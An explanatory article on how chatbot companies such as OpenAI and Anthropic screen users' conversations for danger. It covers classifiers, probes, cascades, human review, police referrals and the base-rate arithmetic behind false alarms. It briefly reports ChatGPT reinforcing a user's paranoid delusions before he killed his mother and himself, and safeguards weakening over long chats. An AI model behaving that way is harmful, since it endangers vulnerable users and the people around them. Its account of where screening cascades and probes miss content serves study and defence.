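# Automated screening of chatbot conversations for signs of danger: how it works, how often it errs, and how it changes what users say

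## What chatbot companies look for in users' messages

AI chatbot companies use automated screening software to check what people write and upload for signs of danger or rule-breaking. The software passes some conversations to trained staff, who read them and decide what to do. In a small number of cases, the company tells the police about the user. What users share is often intimate. ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, has more than 900 million users, and *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes people treating it as a therapist or a digital friend. Researchers and critics therefore ask how often the screening errs, and whether people who know about it withhold things they would otherwise say.

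In a hypothetical case, a man tells a chatbot that his former business partner has ruined him. He says he knows where the partner parks and that the partner "won't see the new year", then asks what time the garage empties. A classifier, which is a model that scores how well content fits a category, gives the message 0.83 for "threat of violence". The company flags anything above 0.80, so the conversation goes to a reviewer. She finds that two weeks earlier the man asked for help plotting a thriller whose victim, like the business partner, was an accountant. She can close the case as fiction, ban the account, or send it to colleagues who investigate further and may call the police. Someone may die if she closes the case and the threat was real, but if she escalates it, police might go to the home of a man who was only writing a novel.

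### The categories of red flag

A red flag is content, or a pattern of use, that a company treats as a possible sign of serious harm. Users agree to much broader rules. For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit conduct ranging from terrorism to academic dishonesty. Most of the concern about danger falls into five categories, which companies have reasons to treat differently.

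**Threats to others** depend on the user's intention, which is seldom clear from the words alone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that people talk to ChatGPT about violence in fictional, historical, political or personal contexts. Some users are planning violence, and the person at risk is usually outside the conversation and unaware of it. OpenAI therefore has people read flagged threats in context and is willing to go to the police.

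When the danger is **suicide or self-harm**, the person at risk is the user, who may be confiding in the chatbot because no one else is available. OpenAI's rules forbid promoting or facilitating self-harm, so a user doesn't break them by writing that he wants to die. The first response is support. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT directs people to the 988 crisis line in the United States and to the Samaritans in Britain.

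**Child sexual abuse material** (CSAM) differs from the other categories because possessing or making it is itself the offence, so the user's purpose matters much less. Software can recognise known images by hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of images investigators have identified. OpenAI reports apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that runs the national reporting hub. The same rules also cover grooming and sextortion, which consist largely of words, so screening for them again depends on context.

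For **weapons**, much of the danger comes from the chatbot's answer. A question about explosives may come from a student or a bomber, and a company can reduce the risk without knowing which by leaving out operational detail. OpenAI extended this approach in October 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, and will withhold practical weapons information from teenagers even when they show no sign of violent intent. The company then doesn't have to guess users' intentions, but historians and curious teenagers get less information.

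**Fraud and hacking** tend to show up as patterns across many messages or accounts. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude, the company's chatbot, to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Any one request in such a campaign might look like ordinary copywriting. Hacking requests can also be legitimate, since security professionals probe systems with permission, so OpenAI's rules prohibit cyber activity that is "malicious or abusive".

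The categories overlap. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report about a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. Such a conversation involves both self-harm, which OpenAI said at the time it would not report to the police, and a threat to another person, which it said it might report.

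### Five kinds of response

Readers of news stories about "flagged" chats easily run together five different events. They differ mainly in who finds out.

The mildest response is a refusal. The developer trains the model to decline to answer, or to give only a partial and general answer, and no employee has to see the exchange. OpenAI said that parts of this training can degrade over a long conversation, so a model that first pointed to a suicide hotline might, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own safeguards.

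A filter is separate software that blocks the reply, though a user may well be unable to tell a block from a refusal. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes detection models that flag harmful content and safety filters that may then stop the chatbot from responding. The company may apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break its rules, and it lifts them after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI also blocks replies automatically, with stronger protections for minors and for people who have not logged in.

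A company can then act against the user's account, with measures ranging from a warning to a permanent ban. OpenAI said in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that the account could be temporarily paused if this happened several times. For attempts to find child abuse material, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes a warning, removal of the conversation and a 24-hour pause. People who persist face longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. When OpenAI bans someone for violence, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal, and OpenAI states that most enforcement stays between the company and the user.

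An alert brings in someone the user knows. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may hear from OpenAI if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, and since July 2026 they also learn if the company has closed the teenager's account over violence. For adults the arrangement is voluntary. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the sequence:

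1. The user nominates one adult, who must accept within a week.
2. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start that conversation directly.
3. A small team of trained reviewers reads the case, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice that self-harm came up, without any transcript.

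Letting users choose the contact in advance partly addresses the privacy objection to telling anyone, but it doesn't help a person in crisis who never signed up.

A referral is a company's own decision to report a user to the police, not a response to a police request for data. OpenAI makes referrals only when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It reports child sexual abuse material separately, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no count of arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Police involvement can cross borders, as in a Brazilian case where OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

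### How the practice became public

OpenAI's investigators earlier searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

In a post about users in mental distress, published on August 26, 2025, OpenAI described how it handles threats. That same week, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued the company. OpenAI said it sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to a small team that can ban accounts. If those reviewers concluded that someone else was in immediate danger of being badly hurt, the company might refer the case to the police. It said it was not currently referring self-harm cases, out of respect for people's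 privacy.

The disclosure drew hostile reactions, which Al-Sibai collected in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Some critics expected armed officers to make a mental health crisis worse. Others predicted that the monitoring would spread under government and corporate pressure. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would stop pranksters from impersonating someone, typing threats and sending the police to the victim's home. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called for ChatGPT conversations to have the kind of privacy people have with a therapist, lawyer or doctor, which made the disclosure look worse. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the free speech group FIRE, was less surprised. He thought that people who had blamed and sued OpenAI over the acts of unwell users had got the guardrails they asked for. These reactions came from people who chose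 to post in public, so they are poor evidence of what most users thought, let alone of whether anyone changed what they typed.

OpenAI published a fuller account on April 28, 2026. It named the company's detection tools, described a second, deeper stage of investigation using structured criteria, and said that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it "may refer" a case to the police, but it now said that it "notif[ies]" law enforcement when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk. It added that its criteria are flexible because a user may pose a danger without stating the target, means and timing of an attack. As written, the 2026 policy makes OpenAI readier to report users. The details remain private, however. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company's October post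 leaves "warning signs" undefined, so users cannot know in advance what would count as one.

The position on self-harm has changed less. The April account still mentions the police only in connection with harm to others, though OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) allows sharing information with parents "or emergency responders" when a teenager's safety requires it.

### What the companies scan, and whether users can opt out

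OpenAI's classifiers check text, images and audio in real time. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists, reports from other users and human review, and it mentions no setting that turns the monitoring off. The German technology site heise online asked in 2025 whether the scanning extended to paying customers who had refused to let OpenAI train on their chats, but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. Anthropic likewise describes its detection models and filters without mentioning any way to decline them. Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI have their own rules for their chatbots, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements don't show what those companies scan.

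Opting out is confusing partly because people read chats for two unrelated purposes. Safety reviewers read conversations that the software has flagged. OpenAI also uses hundreds of contractors to improve the model by reading real conversations and rating the chatbot's replies, Cox reported in September 2026. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it admits that sensitive details get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. A setting that controls training concerns this second kind of reading and may not affect safety review.

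### Terms for errors and for silence

Each conversation has one of four outcomes, depending on whether it is flagged and whether it is dangerous. The numbers in this table are invented and describe 1,000 conversations, 100 of which are dangerous.

| | Truly dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive: 80 | False positive: 40 |
| **Not flagged** | False negative: 20 | True negative: 860 |

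*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are actually dangerous, which in the table is 80 of 120, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of dangerous items that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the system wrongly flags, here 40 of 900, or about 4%. The *base rate* is the share of all screened items that are dangerous, here 10%, which is far higher than any company would expect in practice. Readers can easily confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 33% in the table.

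Published figures often give only one of these measures. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for abusive images, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. One early partner, fal, told OpenAI that its reviewers had confirmed 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags as previously unknown child sexual abuse material, according to Newsroom America. That figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how much the tool missed. Another partner, SafetyKit, measured recall and found that the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. That would make each flag about 1.9 times (100/52) as likely to be right.

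The *threshold* is the score above which a system flags content. Lowering it raises recall but generally produces more false positives. In 2025, OpenAI reported the opposite error. It said that a classifier had underestimated the severity of some content, which then got past its blocks, and that it was adjusting its thresholds. "Threshold" also refers to the standard of danger above which a company reports someone to the police, which people apply rather than software.

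All of these measures assume that someone can establish which conversations were dangerous. A reviewer can usually judge an image by looking at it, but may never learn whether a threat was serious, because a person who harms no one may have been joking, changed their mind, or been stopped by police.

A *chilling effect* occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or enquiry because they fear being watched or punished. The term does not cover a would-be attacker who stops asking a chatbot for help, since screening is meant to prevent that. It does cover a depressed student who stops telling the chatbot how she feels, which leaves her worse off and protects nobody. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender whom Al-Sibai quotes, worried about criminal defence lawyers, who write about crimes for a living and owe their clients confidentiality. The effect depends on what users believe about who might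 be reading, so people who have never heard of the screening cannot be holding back because of it. A person who works with the prompts that OpenAI's contractors read told Cox that users probably do not imagine anyone is analysing their conversations.

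## How a message is scanned, scored and passed to a reviewer

In the hypothetical case, a man wrote that his former business partner "won't see the new year", one classifier scored the message, and a reviewer read it. A real company may run several other checks before an employee sees a message. Most published designs start with checks that need very little computing power, then apply more demanding ones to messages that look suspicious. OpenAI and Anthropic have described parts of their systems, and Google DeepMind has described a tool used in Google's chatbot, Gemini.

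### Matching uploads and words against lists

OpenAI stated in its 2024 transparency report under the European Union's Digital Services Act that it compares every image and video uploaded to its consumer services with a database of known child sexual abuse material.

The comparison uses *perceptual hashes*, fingerprints that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. In a simple version, software shrinks the image to a small grey grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than its neighbour, which produces a string of, say, 64 ones and zeros. The software then counts how many digits differ from those of a known image and treats a small difference, perhaps three digits, as a match.

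OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers explains that a company needs both the matching software and a list of hashes to match against. NCMEC supplies lists, including one for AI-generated material. OpenAI uses a library from Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds child-protection software, along with hashes of images that its own child safety team has flagged.

Matching can find only images that someone has already identified. To find new ones, OpenAI has used a classifier from Thorn. Under the procedure in its 2024 report, OpenAI temporarily removes a flagged file and a moderator reviews it. If the moderator judges it illegal, OpenAI deletes it permanently and reports it to NCMEC. Otherwise, the moderator checks it against the company's ordinary rules. The classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 also indicates separately when an image may be AI-generated, Newsroom America reports.

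Companies cannot test safeguards against child sexual abuse material as freely as they test others. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) points out that American law forbids creating or possessing this material even for testing, so staff may not test a model by trying to make it produce some.

Blocklists work in a similar way on words and web addresses. OpenAI uses lists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images online. A blocklist is fast and needs little computing power, but it doesn't account for context. It would not flag the man's message, which consists of ordinary words about parking and the new year.

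### Classifiers that score each category

A classifier can detect a threat made of ordinary words because it is trained on whole examples. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a free classifier that developers can use in their own products. The classifier gives each text or image a score between 0 and 1 in 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content, illicit advice and violence.

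In OpenAI's example, the classifier scores a single frame from a war film at 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and about 0.002 for threatening harassment, and flags the image. The flag is correct even though nobody is in danger, because the violence category covers any content that depicts death, violence or injury.

The list has a separate category for people who say that they are hurting themselves or intend to, but no equivalent for violence against others. The closest is threatening harassment, which covers harassing language that includes violence or serious harm towards a target. A developer who relied on the general violence score would find it hard to tell the man's threat from his thriller. OpenAI uses a specially trained version of this classifier on parts of its own service, and that version may classify such messages differently.

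To build a classifier of this kind, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The software learns what the unsafe examples have in common. It never receives the policy, so it can learn the wrong pattern. If most of the labelled threats mentioned a weapon, for instance, a threat that mentioned only a parking space might score too low. When the company changes its policy, it has to label new examples and train the classifier again.

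OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes a 2024 version whose scores OpenAI calibrated to reflect how likely content is to belong in a given category. If the calibration is good, about 80 of every 100 items that score 0.8 for a category belong in it, at least when the items resemble those OpenAI used to set the scale. OpenAI also tells developers that it will keep upgrading the model and that rules based on its scores may need adjusting. A company that flags everything above 0.80 could start flagging more or fewer people after an upgrade without changing its rule.

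OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. Even a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag, because it mentions the harmful subject.

### Models that apply a written policy

A newer approach gives the policy to a language model along with the content. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two such models that anyone can download and run. A developer supplies a policy and a message or conversation, and the model returns a classification and its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), both models handle only text, and developers can choose how much reasoning the models do.

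In the business partner case, the policy might read: "Flag statements of intent to hurt a real person. Do not flag fiction, unless the user asks for a real person's movements." The model could then list the man's real grievance and his question about when a real garage empties as evidence of a threat. If the conversation also contained the thriller, the model could take that into account. A reviewer could read the model's reasoning to see which fact decided the result, which she couldn't learn from a score of 0.83 alone.

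The released models follow the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts. Staff can rewrite the policy without retraining the tool, so they often start with strict rules when a new product launches and adjust them as they learn how people use it.

OpenAI acknowledges that these models can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that their reasoning takes time and computing power, which makes them hard to run on every message.

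### Probes that use the chatbot's own calculations

A *probe* is far cheaper. As a chatbot processes text, it turns each *token* (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. The chatbot needs these numbers anyway to write its reply. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

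score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the activations, the w's and b are values the probe learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Probes need far less computation than a separate classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, calculates the difference for Gemma 3 27B, a model that Google has released openly. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model used as a classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues), found that probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being protected.

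It is hard to train a probe to score a reply while the chatbot is still writing it, because the labels apply to whole exchanges and harm may appear only at the end. For example, two exchanges might open with the same chemistry question, but only one might go on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 0.5, because that opening is labelled "harmful" half the time. The 2026 paper avoids this by giving the most weight in training to the places where the probe scores harm highest. Training then barely penalises a low score on the innocent opening. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't get an entire exchange flagged.

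Both of Anthropic's papers deal with requests for dangerous information, and the 2026 tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with hacking. These results show that probes are useful for detecting dangerous requests and take little computation to run. The results are weaker evidence that a probe could tell whether a user means to hurt somebody.

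### Why companies stack the checks

Companies combine these tools because no single one is both cheap enough to run on everything and good enough to rely on. In this arrangement, which engineers call a *cascade*, a cheap check examines all the traffic and passes only what it flags to a more expensive check. Since a flag at the first stage leads only to a closer look, the company can set that stage to flag many messages without refusing large numbers of harmless requests.

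In one of Anthropic's designs, a small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a large one. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, so using the two together cost about 43% as much as checking everything with the large classifier (1/3 + 0.10). The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the combined cost because it ran on every exchange.

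Anthropic then replaced the small classifier with a probe, which uses almost no additional compute and passed on only about 5.5% of traffic. Relative compute use fell to about 0.055, an eighth of its previous level. For exchanges the probe passes on, the final decision combines both scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the large classifier's at 0.45.

| Anthropic's design | Traffic that reaches the large classifier | Computing cost relative to the older system |
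|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply | All prompts | 100% |
| One large classifier that reads prompt and reply together | All | 150% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | About 10% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then large classifier | About 5.5% | 3.5% |

Besides stacking, a more efficient version of the large classifier cut computation by a factor of three on its own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total extra computation at about 1% for traffic on its Claude Opus 4.0 model, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

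Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. If the probe's score is very low, the request goes through, and if it is very high, the system flags it. Only requests in between go to a language model for a second check. For example, if the thresholds were 0.2 and 0.9, a request scoring 0.83 would go to the language model, while one scoring 0.95 would be flagged immediately. Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of requests to the language model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. They also report that a cascade can outperform the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The two results probably describe different settings, since sending 8% of requests to the language model would normally cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them.

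In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small classifiers to pick out anything on the topic, which Safety Reasoner then examines in detail. A biology student's homework may be checked twice, but the student would not notice unless the second check also flagged it. Sometimes Safety Reasoner runs in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, and OpenAI can step in later if the check finds a problem.

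OpenAI has said that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing in some recent launches. That figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%, because Anthropic's covers one system aimed at a narrow set of weapons, while OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner to check generated images and video.

The drawback of this saving is that a cascade's strong classifier examines only what the first screen flags, as *Exstill*, a 2026 paper on computer chips for running language models, notes. If the first screen wrongly passes the man's message as harmless, the strong classifier can't correct the error. Anthropic therefore set its first screen, a small classifier, to flag the vast majority of the harmful examples its own testers had produced.

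### From one message to a whole account

So far the software has examined only a single message or exchange. The man's words about the garage look different to someone who knows that he was working out the plot of a thriller two weeks earlier. Some warning signs also appear only when someone reads several conversations together.

Feeding in more text doesn't solve this. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. One reason is that a probe that averages its scores can miss one alarming paragraph in a hundred harmless pages. One of their solutions was to use the highest scores instead of the average.

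OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced *safety summaries*, short factual notes that carry forward context from a user's earlier conversations when it may bear on a serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, which for now means suicide, self-harm or harm to others. They are meant to help ChatGPT respond more carefully, for example by withholding details or steering the user towards help. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement whether reviewers also see them.

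OpenAI tested the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, in which they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could reflect either many small errors or a few serious ones. It would be about 4.34 if two thirds of the notes scored 4 and the rest scored 5, but also if one in six scored 1, the lowest mark on a five-point scale, and the rest scored 5.

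The difference matters because an error in a note can affect later conversations. If a note recorded that the man had "planned the murder of an accountant" but left out the word "novel", his next message would look much worse.

OpenAI also measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult test conversations written to imitate high-risk situations:

| Test | Improvement in suicide and self-harm cases | Improvement in harm-to-others cases |
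|---|---|---|
| Risk emerges within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Risk emerges across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The results show that the changes helped, but OpenAI gave no starting rates, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT still responds badly. A 50% improvement could take the share of safe responses from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. In everyday chats, the company found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without the summaries.

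Detection can also change which model answers. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that moves sensitive parts of a conversation, such as messages showing signs of acute distress, to a model OpenAI considers better suited to them.

In 2024 OpenAI had software that tracked each account's violations over time, sent warnings automatically and could restrict or close accounts after repeated misuse. OpenAI also asks companies that build products on its models to identify each user with a code that stays the same. OpenAI can then trace abuse to one person without receiving their name or email address, and the company is less likely to lose access because of one customer.

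Companies can also look for patterns across many users without reading individual chats. Anthropic described a tool for this, called Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups that are too small, so an analyst might learn that many accounts are producing near-identical political posts without seeing who wrote them. This makes Clio useful for finding coordinated campaigns and new kinds of misuse, but it would miss a single person making an unusual threat because that conversation would not belong to a large enough group.

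### What reviewers see and decide

Once OpenAI's software flags a conversation or account, a trained employee assesses it. OpenAI said in April 2026 that reviewers consider the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time. They work in secure systems with limited access to user information and must keep what they read confidential.

The reviewer in the hypothetical case can clear the man only because she can look back two weeks and find the thriller. If she could read only the flagged conversation, he would have more privacy but would look more dangerous. OpenAI hasn't said how far back its reviewers can look.

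OpenAI's reviewers have much the same options as she does, and they can also leave a case open at low priority. If they find a violation serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately.

OpenAI has not published the structured criteria it uses to investigate the most serious cases further. A structured assessment generally means that investigators ask the same questions in every case instead of relying on an overall impression. The man has identified a target and hinted at a time and place, but he has not mentioned a weapon. An investigator who required a stated target, means and timing would close his case, whereas OpenAI's flexible approach allows investigators to refer it to the police.

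According to OpenAI's 2024 report, internal experts regularly check the work of the people who review violations, and those reviewers get more training when the experts find patterns of error. The company also has people check samples of the software's decisions.

A user who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal by email or through its support service. Under the 2024 procedure, a person reviewed appeals against account closures. If an appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the action. The company says only that it "may" notify users of an action and the reasons for it, so some people might not know what they are appealing against. Its list of enforcement actions leaves out referrals to the police, and restoring an account would not undo a visit from officers.

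### Alerts to families, and chats that end automatically

When a conversation is about suicide, users who have named a trusted contact get a warning before a reviewer reads it. OpenAI promises in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that without this warning, the conversation will not go to human review and the contact will not be notified. This promise appears in the rules for trusted contacts, so it may not cover reviews for other reasons. OpenAI's account of how it reviews possible violence mentions no advance warning, so users flagged for threats may not know that someone might read their conversation.

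OpenAI's sample alert warns the contact that the system may have misread the conversation. The feature works only on personal ChatGPT accounts, not on employer or university accounts.

OpenAI sends parents alerts about a linked teenager by email, text message or phone notification. It shares only the information they need to keep the teenager safe, and parents cannot read the chats.

OpenAI also uses software to estimate whether users are under 18, which determines the limits that apply to them. It keeps checking for new signals and can move an account into the teenage version of ChatGPT. Constantin reports that adults misclassified as minors can prove their age through an outside company, but this requires them to hand over more personal information.

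In October 2026, OpenAI announced automatic chat endings for people who fixate on violence. No reviewer is required when a chat ends this way. OpenAI is also working on alerts to parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence.

OpenAI's procedures require more human review as the consequences grow. Software can end a chat or send a warning by itself, but a person must approve any message to a trusted contact. This makes sense, because sending a family a mistaken suicide alert does more lasting harm than wrongly ending the chat of a novelist, who can start another one. But under the 2024 procedure, the system that tracked violations could lead to the closure of an account, although OpenAI said that people had typically reviewed the individual violations.

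### What the companies do not publish

OpenAI has described its process in more detail than its results. Its accounts of screening and review omit the thresholds for flagging threats or self-harm, the share of conversations that reviewers read, the number of reviewers, and the time each case takes. The only timing they include is a goal of reviewing trusted-contact cases within an hour. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer has minutes or seconds to check if a flagged message is part of a thriller.

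Error rates are missing as well. OpenAI's 2024 report to the European Union has a section on accuracy and possible errors. It describes staff training and reports that a new version of the moderation classifier scored 42% better on an internal test, but it doesn't give the share of account closures that were mistaken. OpenAI also hasn't said how long it keeps safety summaries or whether users can see and correct them.

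Anthropic has published unusually precise figures for how much computing its weapons classifiers use, including the share of traffic that reaches the stage that uses the most. It is much vaguer on its user safety page, where it acknowledges that its filters can flag harmless messages and miss harmful ones but doesn't say who, if anyone, reads a flagged conversation. Google DeepMind's paper covers only how to detect hacking requests, not what happens to the people who make them.

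OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, on preventing violence, in early 2027.

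## Why searching for rare dangers produces many false alarms

Companies publish little about how often their screening errs, but most flags for a very rare danger are likely to be wrong, even when the software is very accurate. Harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones, so a classifier that misjudges only a tiny share of the harmless ones can produce far more false flags than there are dangerous conversations to find.

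### One classifier and 100 million conversations

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier. The share of all conversations that are dangerous and flagged is the base rate times the recall. The share that are harmless and flagged is the rest of the traffic times the false-positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

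This is a form of Bayes' rule, a theorem about how far new evidence should change a probability.

In an invented example, a company screens 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 contain real planning of violence. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 900 of the dangerous conversations and about 100,000 of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous, is therefore about 900 out of 100,900, or 0.9%.

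This classifier classifies 99.9% of conversations correctly, yet 111 of every 112 flags are wrong. A flag still raises the chance of real planning from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 112. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 1 in 111,000.

The same classifier looks much better when the danger is more common:

| Share of conversations that are dangerous | True flags | False flags | Precision |
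|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% |

If the company tested it on a collection in which half the conversations were dangerous, it would measure a precision of 99.9%.

Human review removes most of the false flags. Suppose reviewers keep 80% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 720 true cases and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 42%. In total, the company misses 280 real cases, 100 that the software never flagged and 180 that reviewers closed. If it reported everyone who remained to the police, most of the people reported would be harmless.

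Reviewing 100,900 flags at five minutes each also takes about 8,400 hours, which is a day's work for roughly 1,050 people on eight-hour shifts.

### How common the warning signs are on ChatGPT

OpenAI has published real base rates for some signs of danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October of that year, estimated how many users and messages show them in a given week:

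| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The message figure for suicide also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit hints, so it is broader than the user figure. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025). The shares imply about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to both groups, so the two numbers can't be added. The announcement has no figure for users who plan to hurt someone else.

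These signs are much more common than the planning in the invented example, so flags for them should be right more often. With the same recall and false-positive rate, about 31% of flags for signs of suicidal thinking and about 8% of flags for signs of psychosis or mania would be correct.

OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that might change substantially as its definitions, methods and users changed. It also warned that small differences in measurement matter a lot when measuring something so rare. For example, if the 0.15% were a raw count from a detector that caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, the true share would be only about 0.06%, and most of the people counted would be false positives. If the detector instead flagged no one wrongly but caught only half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.3%. OpenAI gave no error rates for its measurement,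 so readers can't tell whether the estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

The company itself compared searching for rare dangers to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI again described such cases as rare in its May 2026 announcement about safety summaries, but gave no new percentages. Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026), which excerpts an article from the health news site STAT, still repeated the October estimates that spring.

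### False alarms add up for one person

A low error rate per message can still give a person who writes often a high chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Suppose the software wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and errors are independent. The chance that it flags none of a user's 1,000 harmless messages is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the user has about a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Someone who sends 20 messages a day would send 1,000 in 50 days.

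Real errors aren't independent, because people return to the same subjects and write in the same style. A classifier that mistakes one page of a crime novel for a threat will probably mistake the next page too. Suppose that 1% of users write crime fiction, that the software wrongly flags 10% of their messages, and that it never errs on anyone else's. If everyone writes equally often, the average error rate is still 0.1%, but only about 1% of users ever get a false flag, and each of them gets about 100 per 1,000 messages. The people flagged repeatedly might include novelists, defence lawyers and people who joke darkly about their own lives.

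Mistakes in OpenAI's safety summaries could strengthen this pattern, since they carry over into later chats.

Dependence also makes the estimate for human review less reliable. The reviewer reads the same words that caused the classifier's error, and the false flags she sees are the harmless conversations that look most like threats. If she wrongly confirmed 5% of them instead of 1%, about 5,000 false cases would remain and precision would fall from 42% to 13%. Misses also cluster by user. A man who plans an attack in private slang may go undetected every time he writes, so a longer record doesn't necessarily give the company more chances to catch him.

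### Recognising words and predicting acts

Whether a flag counts as false depends on whether the company was trying to recognize what a conversation contains, such as a statement that the user wants to die, or to predict what the user will do later.

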